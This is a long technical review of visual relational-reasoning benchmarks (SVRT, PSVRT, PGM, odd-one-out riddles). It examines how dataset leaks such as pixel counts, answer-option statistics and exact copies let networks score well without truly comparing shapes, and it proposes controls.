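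Each template works for only one relative position of the patches, so a larger picture needs more templates. Two 4 by 4 patches with a gap between them can have about 1,400 relative positions in a 30-pixel picture, 6,300 in a 60-pixel picture and 62,000 in a 180-pixel picture. Larger patches have more possible patterns, but they don't need more templates. The hypothesis therefore accounts for the effects of both picture size and patch size.

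Kim and colleagues tested two other designs. A relation network takes the features that a convolutional network finds at each location and compares them pair by pair. It had the same difficulty as the plain network and learned nothing at 180 pixels. A Siamese network receives each patch as a separate picture, processes both with the same filters and then combines the results. It learned within 5 million pictures at every size.

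Kim and colleagues concluded that networks need some way of separating objects before comparing them, as attention does in people. The Siamese result supports the idea that separation helps, but the researchers had separated the objects themselves. The result does not show that an ordinary network cannot compare objects.

*Not-So-CLEVR* makes a stronger claim, that networks without feedback have a "fundamental inability" to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) objects that the experiments measure how hard the task is to learn, and that small changes to the network or its training can alter this considerably. For the chessboards, for example, Kim and colleagues restarted from random weights at every picture size. Because they always placed the smaller pictures in the centre of a 180-pixel canvas,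 they could have trained a network on small pictures and then continued with larger ones. If that network had learned the task, the failures at 180 pixels would have been due to the training.

*A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) still described PSVRT as an open challenge. Tong and Pehlevan (2025) later showed in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* that a very basic network, fully connected with two layers, can solve a simpler version. They trained it on a fixed set of patterns, tested it on new ones, and varied how much training could change its internal features. A network whose features changed a lot kept scoring perfectly as the pictures grew, while one whose features stayed close to their random starting values needed many more training patterns and did worse on large pictures.

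Tong and Pehlevan placed the patches on a coarse grid, which made the task easier. A picture three patches wide has nine cells, so there are only 36 possible pairs of positions for two patches. The result still shows that the effect of picture size can depend on the training method. They obtained a similar result for an older task, deciding whether two shapes made of five squares are the same apart from rotation. Its inventors could not get an ordinary network above chance without specially staged training, but Tong and Pehlevan found that such training was unnecessary when the features could change enough.

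### Counting black squares

All these experiments assume that a network has to compare the patterns. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* objects that when two patches differ, PSVRT does not give them the same number of black squares, so a network can often tell them apart by comparing the totals.

How often can be worked out from the generator. Kim and colleagues draw each patch uniformly from all possible patterns, which amounts to a fair coin toss for every square. Two independent 4 by 4 patches therefore involve 32 tosses. To find the chance that their black counts are equal, imagine reversing all the colours in the second patch. The counts were equal exactly when the 32 squares now include 16 black ones. The probability of this is

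C(32, 16) / 2³² ≈ 0.14,

where C(32, 16) is the number of ways to choose 16 squares out of 32. The chance that two independent patches are completely identical is only 1 in 65,536, so it makes no practical difference.

A guesser who answers "same" whenever the counts are equal is right on every identical pair and wrong on 14% of the different pairs. With equally many of each, the accuracy is

1 − 0.14/2 = 93%.

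Even a rough count is useful. A guesser who answers "same" whenever the counts differ by no more than one would be right about 80% of the time.

The total number of black squares in the picture is also a cue. The total is always even for two identical patches, since each black square occurs twice, but it is even only half the time for two different patches. Answering "same" for every even total and "different" for every odd total gives 75% accuracy, and doesn't require knowing where one patch ends and the other begins.

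A network may not be able to learn this second cue. If it overlooks a single square, the remaining total is even half the time in both classes, and the cue is useless. Training proceeds by small improvements, and a nearly correct calculation of odd and even doesn't improve accuracy. Comparing counts tolerates small errors much better. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, the odd-even cue is predictive but hardly available. A network can more easily use the difference in the total's spread, the same cue as in SVRT, which gives about 58% accuracy.

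### Did the networks count?

A subtraction template can either count black squares or compare patterns, depending on its weights. If all the weights in each region have the same size, the filter computes the difference between the two black counts, which is zero for identical patches but also for different patches with equal counts. If the weights differ from square to square, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every pattern produces a different sum, so the result is zero only when the patches are identical. The 2021 review accepts that the networks may have used subtraction templates, but argues that a template that only counts would reflect a flaw in the benchmark and would not explain how a network can compare patterns in general.

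A formula in Tong and Pehlevan illustrates how far sums alone can go. They show that a network with four internal units can perform a same-different task by computing

score = |a + b| − ρ|a − b|,

where a and b are the sums of the numbers in the two inputs and ρ is a large positive constant. A positive score means "same". Identical inputs have equal sums, so the second term disappears. Different inputs usually have different sums, and a large ρ makes the score negative. This works almost perfectly in their mathematical model, where the inputs are random real numbers and sums practically never coincide. With black and white squares, sums often coincide. The perfect scores on their PSVRT pictures must therefore have come from finer comparisons, such as sums with unequal weights.

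The original PSVRT scores allow a similar check. In the easiest conditions, the plain network's accuracy averaged about 95% over training, so its final accuracy must have been at least that high. A network that compared only counts could reach at most 93%. In the hardest conditions, the average was about 80%, which such a network could reach. But this average includes the time the plain network spent at chance before it began to learn, so its final accuracy may have been higher.

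Counting would also fit two of the trends. First, larger patches did not make the task harder. As patches grow from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 squares, equal counts become rarer and the accuracy from counting rises from 91% to 96%. Second, the networks did worse as the number of patches rose, whereas Kim and colleagues expected little or no effect if the networks used subtraction templates. With more patches in a picture, accidental matches in count become more common. Among three different 4 by 4 patches, at least two have the same count about 37% of the time, so answering "same" whenever any two counts match would score about 81%.

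The count cue may also have helped the Siamese network learn so quickly. When each patch is in its own image, the image's average brightness gives the count, wherever the patch is. Still, the Siamese network did about as well on the same-different task as on the spatial one, so it probably exceeded 93% and used more than counts.

A direct test would be to run the trained networks, without further training, on different patches with equal counts. A network that relied only on counts would label every pair "same" and score 50%.

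### Giving every patch eight black squares

The 2021 review recommends matching the patches and suggests that PSVRT with this restriction would probably be the cleanest available test. For 4 by 4 patches, the simplest way to do this is to give every patch exactly eight black squares. That leaves 12,870 of the 65,536 patterns, which is more than enough to keep the task from being trivial. Every patch then has the same count and every pair has a total of 16, so neither of the two cues above gives any information.

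Other totals, such as the number of places where a black square borders a white one, still vary and retain both the odd-even cue and the difference in spread.

A network could also compare the number of black squares in each row. Two different patches with eight black squares each have the same counts in all four rows only about 3.8% of the time, so this method would score about 98%, higher than the 93% available from total counts in the original benchmark.

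Comparing row counts would already score 99.7% on the original benchmark, so it would be misleading to say that matching makes the leak worse. Comparing four numbers is also closer to the intended rule than comparing one, because a network has to find both patches, keep their rows separate and check each row against its counterpart. Comparing all 16 squares individually would be the intended rule itself. The cues range from crude to exact, and a designer has to decide how exact a comparison the test should require.

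The row counts can be matched too. The generator could look for two rows and two columns that cross in a black-white pattern on one row and a white-black pattern on the other, and then reverse the colours of those four squares. This produces a different patch with the same count in every row and every column. Comparing those counts would then be no better than guessing. (A few patterns contain no such arrangement, and the generator would have to skip them.)

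But patches that differ in only four squares are harder to tell apart, so a network might fail because it misses fine detail, not because it hasn't learned to judge sameness. Gradual training, as with the chessboards, could help. It could start with patches that differ in many squares and move towards closely matched ones, with only closely matched pairs in the final test.

### Three patches instead of two

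Earlier in 2021, the Innsbruck group had tried a tighter version of PSVRT, though without matching the counts. In *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non–Local Tasks*, Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021) generated images of only 14 by 14 squares, each with three random 3 by 3 patches. The network had to decide whether two of the three patches were identical.

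They also offered a theoretical reason why convolution should help little. An early layer receives only part of the picture, which doesn't determine which details of a patch will matter when a later layer compares it with another. The early layer therefore has to pass on every detail to allow an exact comparison. There are 512 possible 3 by 3 patches, so describing two of them takes 18 bits, and ignoring their order saves only about one. This leaves nearly all of the comparison to the final, fully connected layers, which receive information from the whole picture.

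A separate experiment supports the idea that this remaining work is hard. Stabinger and colleagues gave fully connected networks lists of ten numbers and asked whether any number occurred at least five times. When the lists were sorted, so that equal numbers were next to each other, a network with ten internal units reached 99% accuracy after training on 4,000 lists. With the same number of unsorted lists, no fully connected network did better than about 80%, even with far more units.

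However, the theoretical argument applies only to exact comparison. An early layer could reduce each 3 by 3 patch to its number of black pixels, which has only ten possible values. Among three different patches, at least two have the same count a little under half the time, so a network that compared only counts could still score about 76%.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network that had already learned to classify photographs, on a continuous supply of new pictures. It needed about 3 million pictures to reach 98%, but only about 500,000 when they put each patch in its own colour channel, which separated the patches for the network. Counting can't explain a score of 98% in either case. The sixfold difference is further evidence that much of the difficulty lies in separating the patches.

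With only 50,000 training pictures, the network fitted its training data but scored about 60% on the test pictures. Stabinger and colleagues attribute this small success to some overlap between the two sets, which they had not tried to prevent. But exact repeats should be extremely rare if the patches can appear anywhere in the picture. The network could easily reach 60% by roughly comparing the number of black squares in each patch. The researchers could check this by giving every patch four black squares, which should lower the score to 50% if the counts were responsible.

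## Multiple-choice puzzles whose options reveal the answer, 2017 to 2022

A program that generates multiple-choice puzzles must also draw wrong answers, and how it makes them can reveal the right one. In 2018, a network that received only the eight options for each puzzle, and never the puzzle itself, picked the right answer 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

### How a program makes a matrix puzzle

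The puzzles were matrix puzzles, which psychologists have used in intelligence tests since the 1930s. Each is a three-by-three grid with a picture in every cell except the last. The pictures follow a rule, for example that each picture in a row contains one more shape than the one before it. The solver has to work out the rule and choose the picture that completes the grid, usually from eight options.

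The psychologist John Raven designed his puzzles by hand. Wang and Su (2015) automated the work in *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices*. Their program picks one or more rules, each governing an attribute such as size or shape, and fills the grid with values that obey them. It can also vary other attributes at random as a distraction. The rules determine the right answer, and the program makes seven wrong options by altering that answer.

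Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, borrowed from this work to build a much larger set, the Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), with 1.2 million training puzzles. Each puzzle has one to four rules. A rule may be a progression, such as shapes getting darker along a row, or a logical relation. Under OR, for instance, the third picture contains everything in either of the first two. Barrett and colleagues do not explain how they made the wrong options.

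### 97% on one test and 33% on another

A year earlier, *The IQ of Neural Networks* (Hoshen and Werman, 2017) had reported much better results on simpler puzzles. Each puzzle showed two pictures, such as a triangle and the same triangle rotated, and the network chose the next picture in the sequence from four options. Seven networks with four convolutional layers, each trained on a single kind of change, averaged 97%. One network trained on all the kinds together scored 92.8%.

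Barrett and colleagues tested a similar four-layer network on PGM, and it scored 33.0%. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* suggests that this contrast may mean something is wrong with the 2017 puzzles. Either the network memorised them, or they contain statistical regularities that give away the answer.

The contrast alone is weak evidence, because PGM is harder in several ways. It has eight pictures to interpret instead of two, up to four rules at once, and random distractions. It also has twice as many options, but that explains little of the gap. If a network can identify the right answer to some puzzles and guesses the rest at random, a score of 92.8% with four options means it can identify about 90% of the answers, and 33.0% with eight options means about 23%.

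Hoshen and Werman did not test a network on the options alone, so nobody knows how much the options revealed about the answer. But they trained a second network to draw the next picture without any options, so a leak in the options can't explain its drawings. These were blurred but close to the correct pictures for rotation, size, colour and reflection.

However, the reflection puzzles have a different weakness. At each step, the generator reflects the shape and then rotates it by a fixed angle. A reflection followed by a rotation is another reflection, and repeating a reflection undoes it. The correct third picture is therefore an exact copy of the first, as long as both operations use the same centre. A network only needs to find the option that matches the first picture, although Hoshen and Werman assumed it would have to infer the angle. Their network scored 100% on these puzzles.

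The network trained on generated puzzles also correctly answered 38 of 40 questions from a real intelligence test, so it had not just learned a quirk of the puzzle generator. But most of those questions involved reflection or addition, and matching an option to the first picture may have worked on them too.

### Hiding the question

An *answers-only baseline* is the score of a network given the answer options but not the question. For PGM, Barrett and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a large convolutional network, on the eight options of each puzzle without the grid. It scored 22.4%.

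Random guessing among eight options gives 12.5%, and with 200,000 test puzzles the result would almost never differ from that by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A network that can't see the grid can score ten points higher only if the options themselves leak information about which one is right. This score is therefore not a chance baseline, although the 2021 review says it "can be seen as the random baseline accuracy".

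The leak matters more for weak networks than for strong ones. The simple network scored 33.0%, which is 20.5 points above chance, and the answers-only network achieved almost half of that gain without seeing the grid. The best network of 2018, the Wild Relation Network, scored 62.6%, about 50 points above chance. If it used the leak as well as the answers-only network did, the leak could account for at most a fifth of its gain.

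It probably could not. The Wild Relation Network combines the grid with one option at a time, gives that option a score, and finally picks the option with the highest score. It never compares the options with each other, so it can only use cues visible in a single option. The answers-only network received all eight options together and could use both kinds of cue. (Later models did much better on PGM. By 2022 the best had passed human accuracy, according to Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues (2022), in *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning*.)

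The size of the leak depends on the rule. On puzzles with a single rule, the answers-only network scored 30.1% for OR, 17.2% for AND and 15.7% for progressions. A bias toward crowded pictures might explain part of this. OR tends to produce a crowded answer, while AND tends to produce a sparse one because it keeps only what the first two pictures share. Without the grid, the network can't detect which relation applies, so the same bias would help with OR and hurt with AND. Barrett and colleagues did not look into the cause.

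Barrett and colleagues also ran generalisation tests, in which the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles in a specified way. They tested the answers-only network in the same way:

| Test puzzles | Wild Relation Network | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Sizes or shades between the training values | 64.4% | 18.4% |
| New pairings of familiar rules | 41.9% | 15.0% |
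| New pairings of attributes | 27.2% | 12.7% |
| New rules made from familiar parts | 19.0% | 11.6% |
| Sizes or shades beyond the training values | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Rules about line type, absent from training | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Rules about shape colour, absent from training | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The Wild Relation Network scored 27 points more than the answers-only network on new pairings of familiar rules, which is good evidence that it had learned something about the rules. In the last two rows the scores are equal, so seeing the grid did not help. The low scores in the right-hand column show only that the cues learned in training did not carry over to the test puzzles. A network trained on the options of those puzzles might have found other cues.

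An answers-only network can score near chance even when the options reveal the answer. Barrett and colleagues trained some networks to name the rules of each puzzle as well as answer it. This raised the Wild Relation Network's accuracy from 62.6% to 76.9% but lowered the answers-only network's from 22.4% to 13.5%. The options revealed as much as before, but the answers-only network failed to learn from them, perhaps because it was also being trained to name rules that weren't visible in its input. An answers-only score is therefore a lower limit on the leak.

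### Finding the answer by majority vote

How could options reveal the answer when each one looks plausible? Suppose that the right answer is a large black triangle, and that the generator makes each wrong option by changing one of its three attributes. Three options have a different shape, two have a different size and two have a different colour:

| Option | Shape | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
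| 1 | square | large | black |
| 2 | triangle | small | black |
| 3 | triangle | large | white |
| 4 | circle | large | black |
| 5 | triangle | large | black |
| 6 | triangle | medium | black |
| 7 | star | large | black |
| 8 | triangle | large | grey |

Five of the eight options are triangles, six are large and six are black. Anyone who picks the most common value of each attribute gets a large black triangle, option 5, without seeing the grid. This works for any puzzle built in the same way, because each wrong option matches the right answer on two of the three attributes. The right value of an attribute is in the majority as long as fewer than four options change it.

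Wang and Su arrived at this pattern because they wanted every rule to be necessary. They required that a solver who misses any one rule still face at least two possible answers. The most efficient way to ensure this is to make each wrong option break exactly one rule, as their procedure does. With three rules, it divides the seven wrong options among them 3, 2 and 2 or 3, 3 and 1. In both cases, a solver who ignores the grid could still find the answer by a vote among the options.

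On PGM, the answers-only network scored 22.1% on puzzles with three rules and 23.6% on puzzles with one. If a vote among the options had worked, the network should have scored far higher with three rules, because with one rule all the wrong options would differ from the answer in the same attribute. Either the PGM options do not allow a vote, or the network did not learn to use one.

People can use the vote too, and psychologists call it "counting". Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023) report in *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* that it identifies the answer to about half the puzzles in Raven's advanced test. They also report that strategies of this kind solve 35% to 75% of the puzzles in four other published tests.

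### Balanced options

Pallentin and colleagues designed the HeiQ test so that counting values would not reveal the answer. For a puzzle with three rules, they choose one right and one wrong value for each of the three attributes and use all eight combinations as options. In the example, these could be every combination of triangle or square, large or small, and black or white. Each value appears in four options and each pair of values in two, so neither value of an attribute is more common. Finding one rule still leaves a solver with four options, and finding two rules leaves two.

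The design also makes mistakes informative, because each wrong option corresponds to a particular set of missed rules. In a group of 72 people, HeiQ scores correlated somewhat more strongly with final school grades than scores on Raven's advanced test did (0.49 versus 0.38 in absolute value), though the difference was only just statistically significant.

Even when balancing ensures that no value is more common than another among the options, the values themselves can still give away information about the answer. Suppose there are ten shades of grey and the rule is that shapes get darker along each row. If the generator picks three shades at random and sorts them, the right answer has the darkest of the three. A wrong shade picked at random from the other nine will be lighter than the right one about 81% of the time. A guesser who always prefers the darker shade and guesses the other two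 attributes at random would choose the right option about 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. If all three attributes followed such progressions, the guesser could be right about 52% of the time (0.806³).

A generator could remove this leak as well by using every set of eight options in eight different puzzles, with a different option as the right answer each time. The options would then contain no information about the answer, so no answers-only strategy could beat 12.5% on the whole collection. The generator would need to build a grid that makes each option correct, so in the example some rows would have to get lighter instead of darker.

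*V-PROM* (Teney, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a simpler design for matrix puzzles made from photographs. Each photograph has one relevant property, such as the kind of object or the number of objects, and the seven wrong options show other values of that property. All eight options have different values, so counting repeated values does not reveal the answer. As a check, Teney and colleagues trained their best network with the pictures in the grid shuffled, and it scored 12.5%, exactly chance.

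This check would have missed a majority-vote shortcut because the network, like the Wild Relation Network, scored each option separately. It could only have found cues within a single option, such as a type of object that was the right answer unusually often. Testing a network that sees all the options at once is a stronger check.

Some designers of tests for people have dropped the options. *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing* describes formats in which the test-taker draws the missing picture or builds it by clicking on parts of the empty cell. Without options, there are none to leak the answer, but the question and the answer can still match, as they do in Hoshen and Werman's reflection puzzles.

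### Forty-five riddles with an odd one out

An odd-one-out puzzle consists only of its options, so researchers can't check for shortcuts by hiding the question and testing a network on the options alone, and need a different control.

Woźniak, Jónsson and colleagues (2022), in *On the visual analytic intelligence of neural networks*, studied 45 riddles from a 2006 experiment on people's understanding of geometry. Each riddle has six frames. Five share a geometric property, such as symmetry, and the solver has to find the one that lacks it. People in the original experiment answered 66.8% of the riddles correctly on average, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

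The experiment had only one version of each riddle, so Woźniak and colleagues wrote 45 generators to produce more. They trained two kinds of network, one that compares every pair of frames and one, loosely modelled on human eye movements, that processes the frames in sequence and stores information about earlier ones. The best networks averaged about 99% when each was trained on a single riddle, and one network trained on all 45 riddles reached 97.0%.

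The generators set the grey levels of the background and the drawing at random for each frame, so that brightness does not mark the odd one. They also check that no two frames are identical pixel by pixel, because a network might otherwise have found the odd frame by detecting that some of the others were exact copies of each other.

Even with both safeguards, the odd frame in a given riddle always differs from the others in the same way. In a riddle about parallel lines, for example, the five ordinary frames always show parallel lines and the odd frame never does. A person who sees the riddle once has to compare the frames to find what they have in common, but a network trained on 2,560 examples of it could learn that a frame without parallel lines is the odd one. It could then judge each frame on its own, which would make the task ordinary image classification. This is an inference from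 how the generators work, and Woźniak and colleagues did not test it.

The single network trained on all the riddles would have more to learn, since it would also have to recognise which riddle a frame came from. It should usually be able to do this if the riddles look different, and its accuracy was only about two points lower.

In early attempts, Woźniak and colleagues tried fully connected networks and ResNets, which scored about 17%, no better than chance. This failure doesn't show that a network has to compare frames to solve the puzzles. Both of the successful designs apply the same weights to every frame, so whatever they learn about a frame in one position also applies to the other five. A network that receives all six frames as one input may have to learn the property separately for each position, and 2,560 examples may be too few for that.

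Woźniak and colleagues also examined the activity inside the comparing network. They found a distinctive pattern whenever the odd frame came first in a pair, which they interpret as a sign of comparison. But a network that judged only the first frame of each pair would also produce a distinctive pattern for those pairs. This can be checked because the network also pairs each frame with itself. If the odd frame paired with itself produces the distinctive pattern too, the network did not need another frame to recognise the odd one.

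A one-frame control would show whether the riddles require comparison. The researchers would train a network to classify single frames as "odd" or "ordinary". For each test riddle, it would score the six frames separately, and the frame with the highest "odd" score would be its answer. If this network also reached about 99%, the riddles could be solved without comparing frames. If it stayed near 17%, the successful networks must have compared them.

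Even a high score in this control would not show how the original networks solved the riddles. To test that, the researchers could run the trained networks, without further training, on reversed riddles in which five frames lack the property and one has it. If the property is parallel lines, a network that picks the frame unlike the others would choose the only frame with parallel lines, while a network that had learned to pick a frame without them would choose one of the other five and score close to zero.

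Woźniak and colleagues warn that the networks' 99% and people's 66.8% are not directly comparable, because the networks trained on examples of the same riddles used in the test. If the networks judged single frames, they were also doing a different task from the people.

### Changing what counts as odd

Compositional Visual Relations, a set of odd-one-out puzzles by Zerroug and colleagues, controls the odd picture more tightly. It has 103 rules about randomly drawn outlines, and each puzzle has four pictures, so chance accuracy is 25%. Three pictures follow one rule and the fourth follows another, which may differ from the first only in the relations being tested. In a puzzle about size and shape, for instance, the generator can't make the odd picture differ systematically in colour.

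For some rules, the generator also changes what counts as odd. In one type of puzzle, the pictures show groups of matching shapes, and the generator chooses the number and size of the groups for each puzzle. A picture with three groups of two can be ordinary in one puzzle and odd in another, so a network can't classify it without looking at the other pictures. If a rule always contrasts the same two arrangements, a network may still be able to judge each picture alone. Researchers would therefore have to run the one-frame control separately for each rule.

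A network that has to compare pictures may still rely on a shortcut. Zerroug and colleagues suspect that networks solve some counting puzzles by adding up the pixels, because a picture with more objects usually contains more ink. A generator could equalise the totals by drawing smaller shapes in the pictures that have more of them, but then their size would reveal the odd one out. Varying the sizes at random within each picture would make both cues less reliable without removing either.

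Zerroug and colleagues also checked whether networks that had learned a combination of relations could handle the individual relations. When a network scored above 80% on a combined rule, they tested it, without further training, on the elementary rules that make up the combination. The networks did worse on the elementary rules, although these should be easier for anyone who understands the combination. This may be because the networks had found some feature of the combined pictures that let them answer correctly without separating the relations.

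## What near-perfect scores on shape comparison showed, 2019 to 2025

In 2016, GoogLeNet could not classify pairs of SVRT shapes as identical or different. By 2021, larger networks had learned all 23 SVRT problems, including the comparisons. But SVRT's identical shapes are exact copies and its different shapes seldom look alike, so a network could do well on the comparisons by a much cruder method than comparing two outlines. Most trained networks did badly when researchers tested them on other kinds of shapes.

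### How networks solved SVRT

According to *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, Messina and colleagues took the first step in 2019 with four comparison problems: two identical shapes (problem 1), two identical pairs (5), mirror images (20), and resized and rotated copies (21). They took large networks already trained to classify photographs, trained them on 400,000 pictures, and reached about 95% or more on all four problems.

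In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on far fewer pictures, 28,000 per problem, again after pretraining on photographs. It scored at least 93% on all 23 problems. Its lowest score was on mirror images, where the small networks of Kim and colleagues had reached only 56% with a million pictures.

Pretraining probably accounts for part of the improvement. In *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 from random weights and found that it needed 120,000 pictures to do well on problem 21. The pretrained network scored 99% on that problem with 28,000 pictures, although the two training procedures also differed in other ways.

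In another experiment, Vaishnav and colleagues pretrained a network on SVRT pictures with shuffled labels, so it could learn what the pictures look like but not the rules. They then froze its convolutional layers and trained only the classification layers on each problem. This worked better than pretraining on photographs. Pretraining may therefore help partly by teaching a network useful visual features, even without any notion of sameness.

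Comparison was still harder to learn than position. With only 1,000 training pictures, Funke and colleagues' network scored at least 96% on every problem about position, size or grouping, but as low as 56% on the comparison problems. Yet the network reached 86% with just 100 pictures on problem 15, a comparison problem that asks whether four shapes are identical. Vaishnav and colleagues suspect a shortcut, because four identical shapes form a regular square, while four different ones look more like a trapezoid.

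### Whether comparison requires feedback

Feedback connections carry information from later stages of a network back to earlier ones. Kim and colleagues had argued that networks probably need feedback, in the form of attention or working memory, to compare objects. ResNet-50 has no feedback, and Funke and colleagues conclude from its scores that feedback is not strictly necessary for these problems. They add that any feedback network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a longer network without feedback, by giving each step its own copy of the layers. Feedback may still make a network smaller or easier to train.

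In *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* (2021), Alamia and colleagues recorded brain activity while people judged either sameness or spatial relations. The two tasks produced different signals, which the researchers interpret as a sign of feedback processes such as attention and working memory. People may use feedback for a task that a machine can do without it, so this interpretation and the earlier argument could both be right.

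Funke and colleagues also warn against comparing people and networks on small training sets. People have looked at objects all their lives, so their ability to learn an SVRT problem from a few pictures doesn't show that they would learn it quickly without that experience.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that a high score on SVRT requires comparison. If a network without feedback solves these problems by a shortcut, its success shows only that the shortcut doesn't need feedback. Funke and colleagues limit their conclusion to SVRT and say that the results might not hold on other tests.

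### Matching a few features

According to the 2021 review, SVRT overestimates how well networks compare shapes. The generator draws different shapes independently, so they rarely look alike. Two shapes that roughly resemble each other are therefore almost always identical, so a network may only need to check a few local features.

A short calculation shows how few might be enough. Suppose a network answers "same" whenever certain features of the two outlines match, such as the number of sharp corners. It is right on every identical pair and wrong only on different pairs that happen to match. If m is the fraction of different pairs that match, then

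accuracy = 1 − m/2.

One feature with four equally common values gives m = 1/4 and an accuracy of 87.5%. Two independent features of this kind give 97%, and three give 99%, so a network could score 99% while sorting outlines into only 64 types.

To look for signs of this, the Innsbruck group trained a ResNet-50 on 28,000 pictures of problem 1. The network scored above 90%. The group then examined pictures of different shapes that it had labelled "same". In one, both shapes have three sharp corners, and in another, both have two sharp corners and a larger arch.

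A network that matched only a few features would make such errors, but so would one that compared whole outlines imprecisely, since it would also fail most often on lookalikes. To distinguish these explanations, a generator could copy a shape and change one stretch of the copy's outline without changing the number or kind of corners. A network that only matched corners would classify all these pairs as "same", however large the change, while one that compared whole outlines would make fewer errors as the change grew.

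### Exact copies in the spectrum

Exact copying provides a different cue. In *Few-Shot Abstract Visual Reasoning With Spectral Features*, Bohn, Hu and Ling (2019) made this cue easy for networks to use by converting each picture into its amplitude spectrum, where exact copies produce evenly spaced dark stripes. The amplitude spectrum is similar to the spectral measurements used with boosting in 2011.

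The direction and spacing of the stripes change with the positions of the shapes, so a network would normally need many examples to learn to detect the stripes. Bohn and colleagues dealt with this by applying a filter that replaces each value in the spectrum with the 10th percentile of the surrounding values.

For example, suppose two identical shapes each contribute a strength of 1. Their combined strength varies between 0 and 2 across the stripes, and if every degree of overlap between the waves is equally common, the filtered value is about 0.31. If two different shapes contribute 1 and 0.5, the combined strength never falls below 0.5, and the filtered value is about 0.55. The filtered spectrum is therefore darker when the shapes are copies, wherever the stripes are, so the network only has to judge brightness.

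Bohn and colleagues tested four ways of learning from very few examples. One combined a pretrained network with a simple search for the most similar training picture. On problem 1, it scored 51% on the original pictures, 63% on the unfiltered spectra and 89% on the filtered spectra. The other three methods reached almost 100% on the filtered spectra. According to the paper, these results required ten labelled pictures, though the 2021 review lists 20.

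The table compares the best of the four methods with Funke and colleagues' ResNet-50, whose scores the review read off a published graph:

| Problem | What the network has to detect | Filtered spectrum, 10 pictures | ResNet-50, 1,000 pictures | ResNet-50, 28,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two identical shapes | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| 5 | Two identical pairs | 96% | 69% | 99% |
| 15 | Four identical shapes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
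| 22 | Three identical shapes in a row | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| 16 | Mirrored or unmirrored copies | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | Three pairs or two groups of three | 61% | 61% | 100% |
| 19 | Identical apart from size | 57% | 76% | 99% |
| 20 | Mirror images | 56% | 56% | 93% |
| 21 | Identical apart from size and rotation | 51% | 70% | 99% |

The spectrum is almost useless when the second shape is resized, mirrored or rotated, because that shape is no longer an exact copy. It also fails on Problem 7, where both classes consist entirely of exact copies, so finding a copy does not reveal the class.

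The rule in problem 16 concerns mirror images, but its classes also differ in how many exact copies they contain. When all six shapes are unmirrored copies, they form 15 identical pairs. When three are mirrored, only six pairs are identical. In problem 7, the corresponding numbers are six and three. This smaller difference may explain why the spectrum helps with problem 16 but hardly at all with problem 7, though Bohn and colleagues did not test this explanation.

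### Is exact copying a leak?

Whether detecting copies counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers want to test. In problem 1, two shapes are "identical" if one is an exact copy of the other, so a method that detects copies applies that rule. The spectral method might transfer to other shapes better than an ordinary network, but Bohn and colleagues tested it only on SVRT.

If the task is meant to test a broader idea of sameness, making the matching shapes exact copies leaks the answer. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* takes this view, arguing that sameness in these tasks should depend on abstract visual concepts rather than matching pixels. Testing the broader idea would require matching shapes that are not copies, such as two slightly different hand drawings of one outline.

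Matching a few rough features is a shortcut under either definition, because it fails when the generator draws two different shapes that look alike.

ResNet-50 scored 99% on both problem 19 and problem 21, so it must have used something other than exact copying. Either rough features or a real ability to compare shapes could explain these scores, since resizing or rotating an outline does not change rough features such as its number of corners. We can't tell which it was from SVRT's own pictures, because the generator draws so few lookalikes.

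The spectral result also provides little evidence about what ordinary networks can discover because, as the 2021 review points out, Bohn and colleagues' preprocessing had already done the hard part of finding the repetition.

### Testing on new kinds of shapes

Puebla and Bowers carried out the first large generalisation test of this kind in 2022. They trained convolutional networks on SVRT's problem 1 and tested them on other shapes under the same rule. According to the summary in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (Puebla and Bowers, 2023), the networks did well on shapes resembling the training shapes, such as irregular polygons, but often misclassified bent lines and arrows.

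Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with 13 new types of shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on 28,000 SVRT pictures scored 99.0% on unseen pictures of the same kind. It averaged 68.9% on the 13 new types and exceeded 90% on only two of them, irregular polygons and polygons with a gap in the outline.

The look of the lines is one of two changes in these tests that could have caused errors. Puebla and Bowers drew one set of irregular polygons with lines two pixels wide instead of one, and another with the shapes filled in. The differences between the shapes were as large as before, yet ResNet-50 scored below 90% on both sets. Its filters may have become specialised for thin outlines and failed to represent the new shapes properly, before any comparison took place.

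The other change made different shapes harder to tell apart. In one set, two rectangles differ in height or in width but never both. In another, two straight lines differ only in length. SVRT lacks such similar pairs, and a network that had learned to count corners would call every one of them "same". An average over all 13 types mixes the two sources of error.

A control could help explain why a network trained to compare SVRT shapes fails on filled shapes or arrows. Researchers could use the same pictures for a comparison task and a spatial task, as in PSVRT. They could train a second network to judge whether two SVRT shapes lie side by side, then test it on filled shapes or arrows. If it still did well while the comparison network failed, unfamiliar lines would not be enough to explain the failure.

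Newer designs did only somewhat better. Puebla and Bowers tested six networks designed to separate a picture into objects. The best, which moves its attention around the picture and stores what it finds in a memory, averaged 79.8% on the new shapes, but two of the six did slightly worse than ResNet-50. Even after more varied training, on nine types of shapes, networks still did much worse on four unfamiliar ones.

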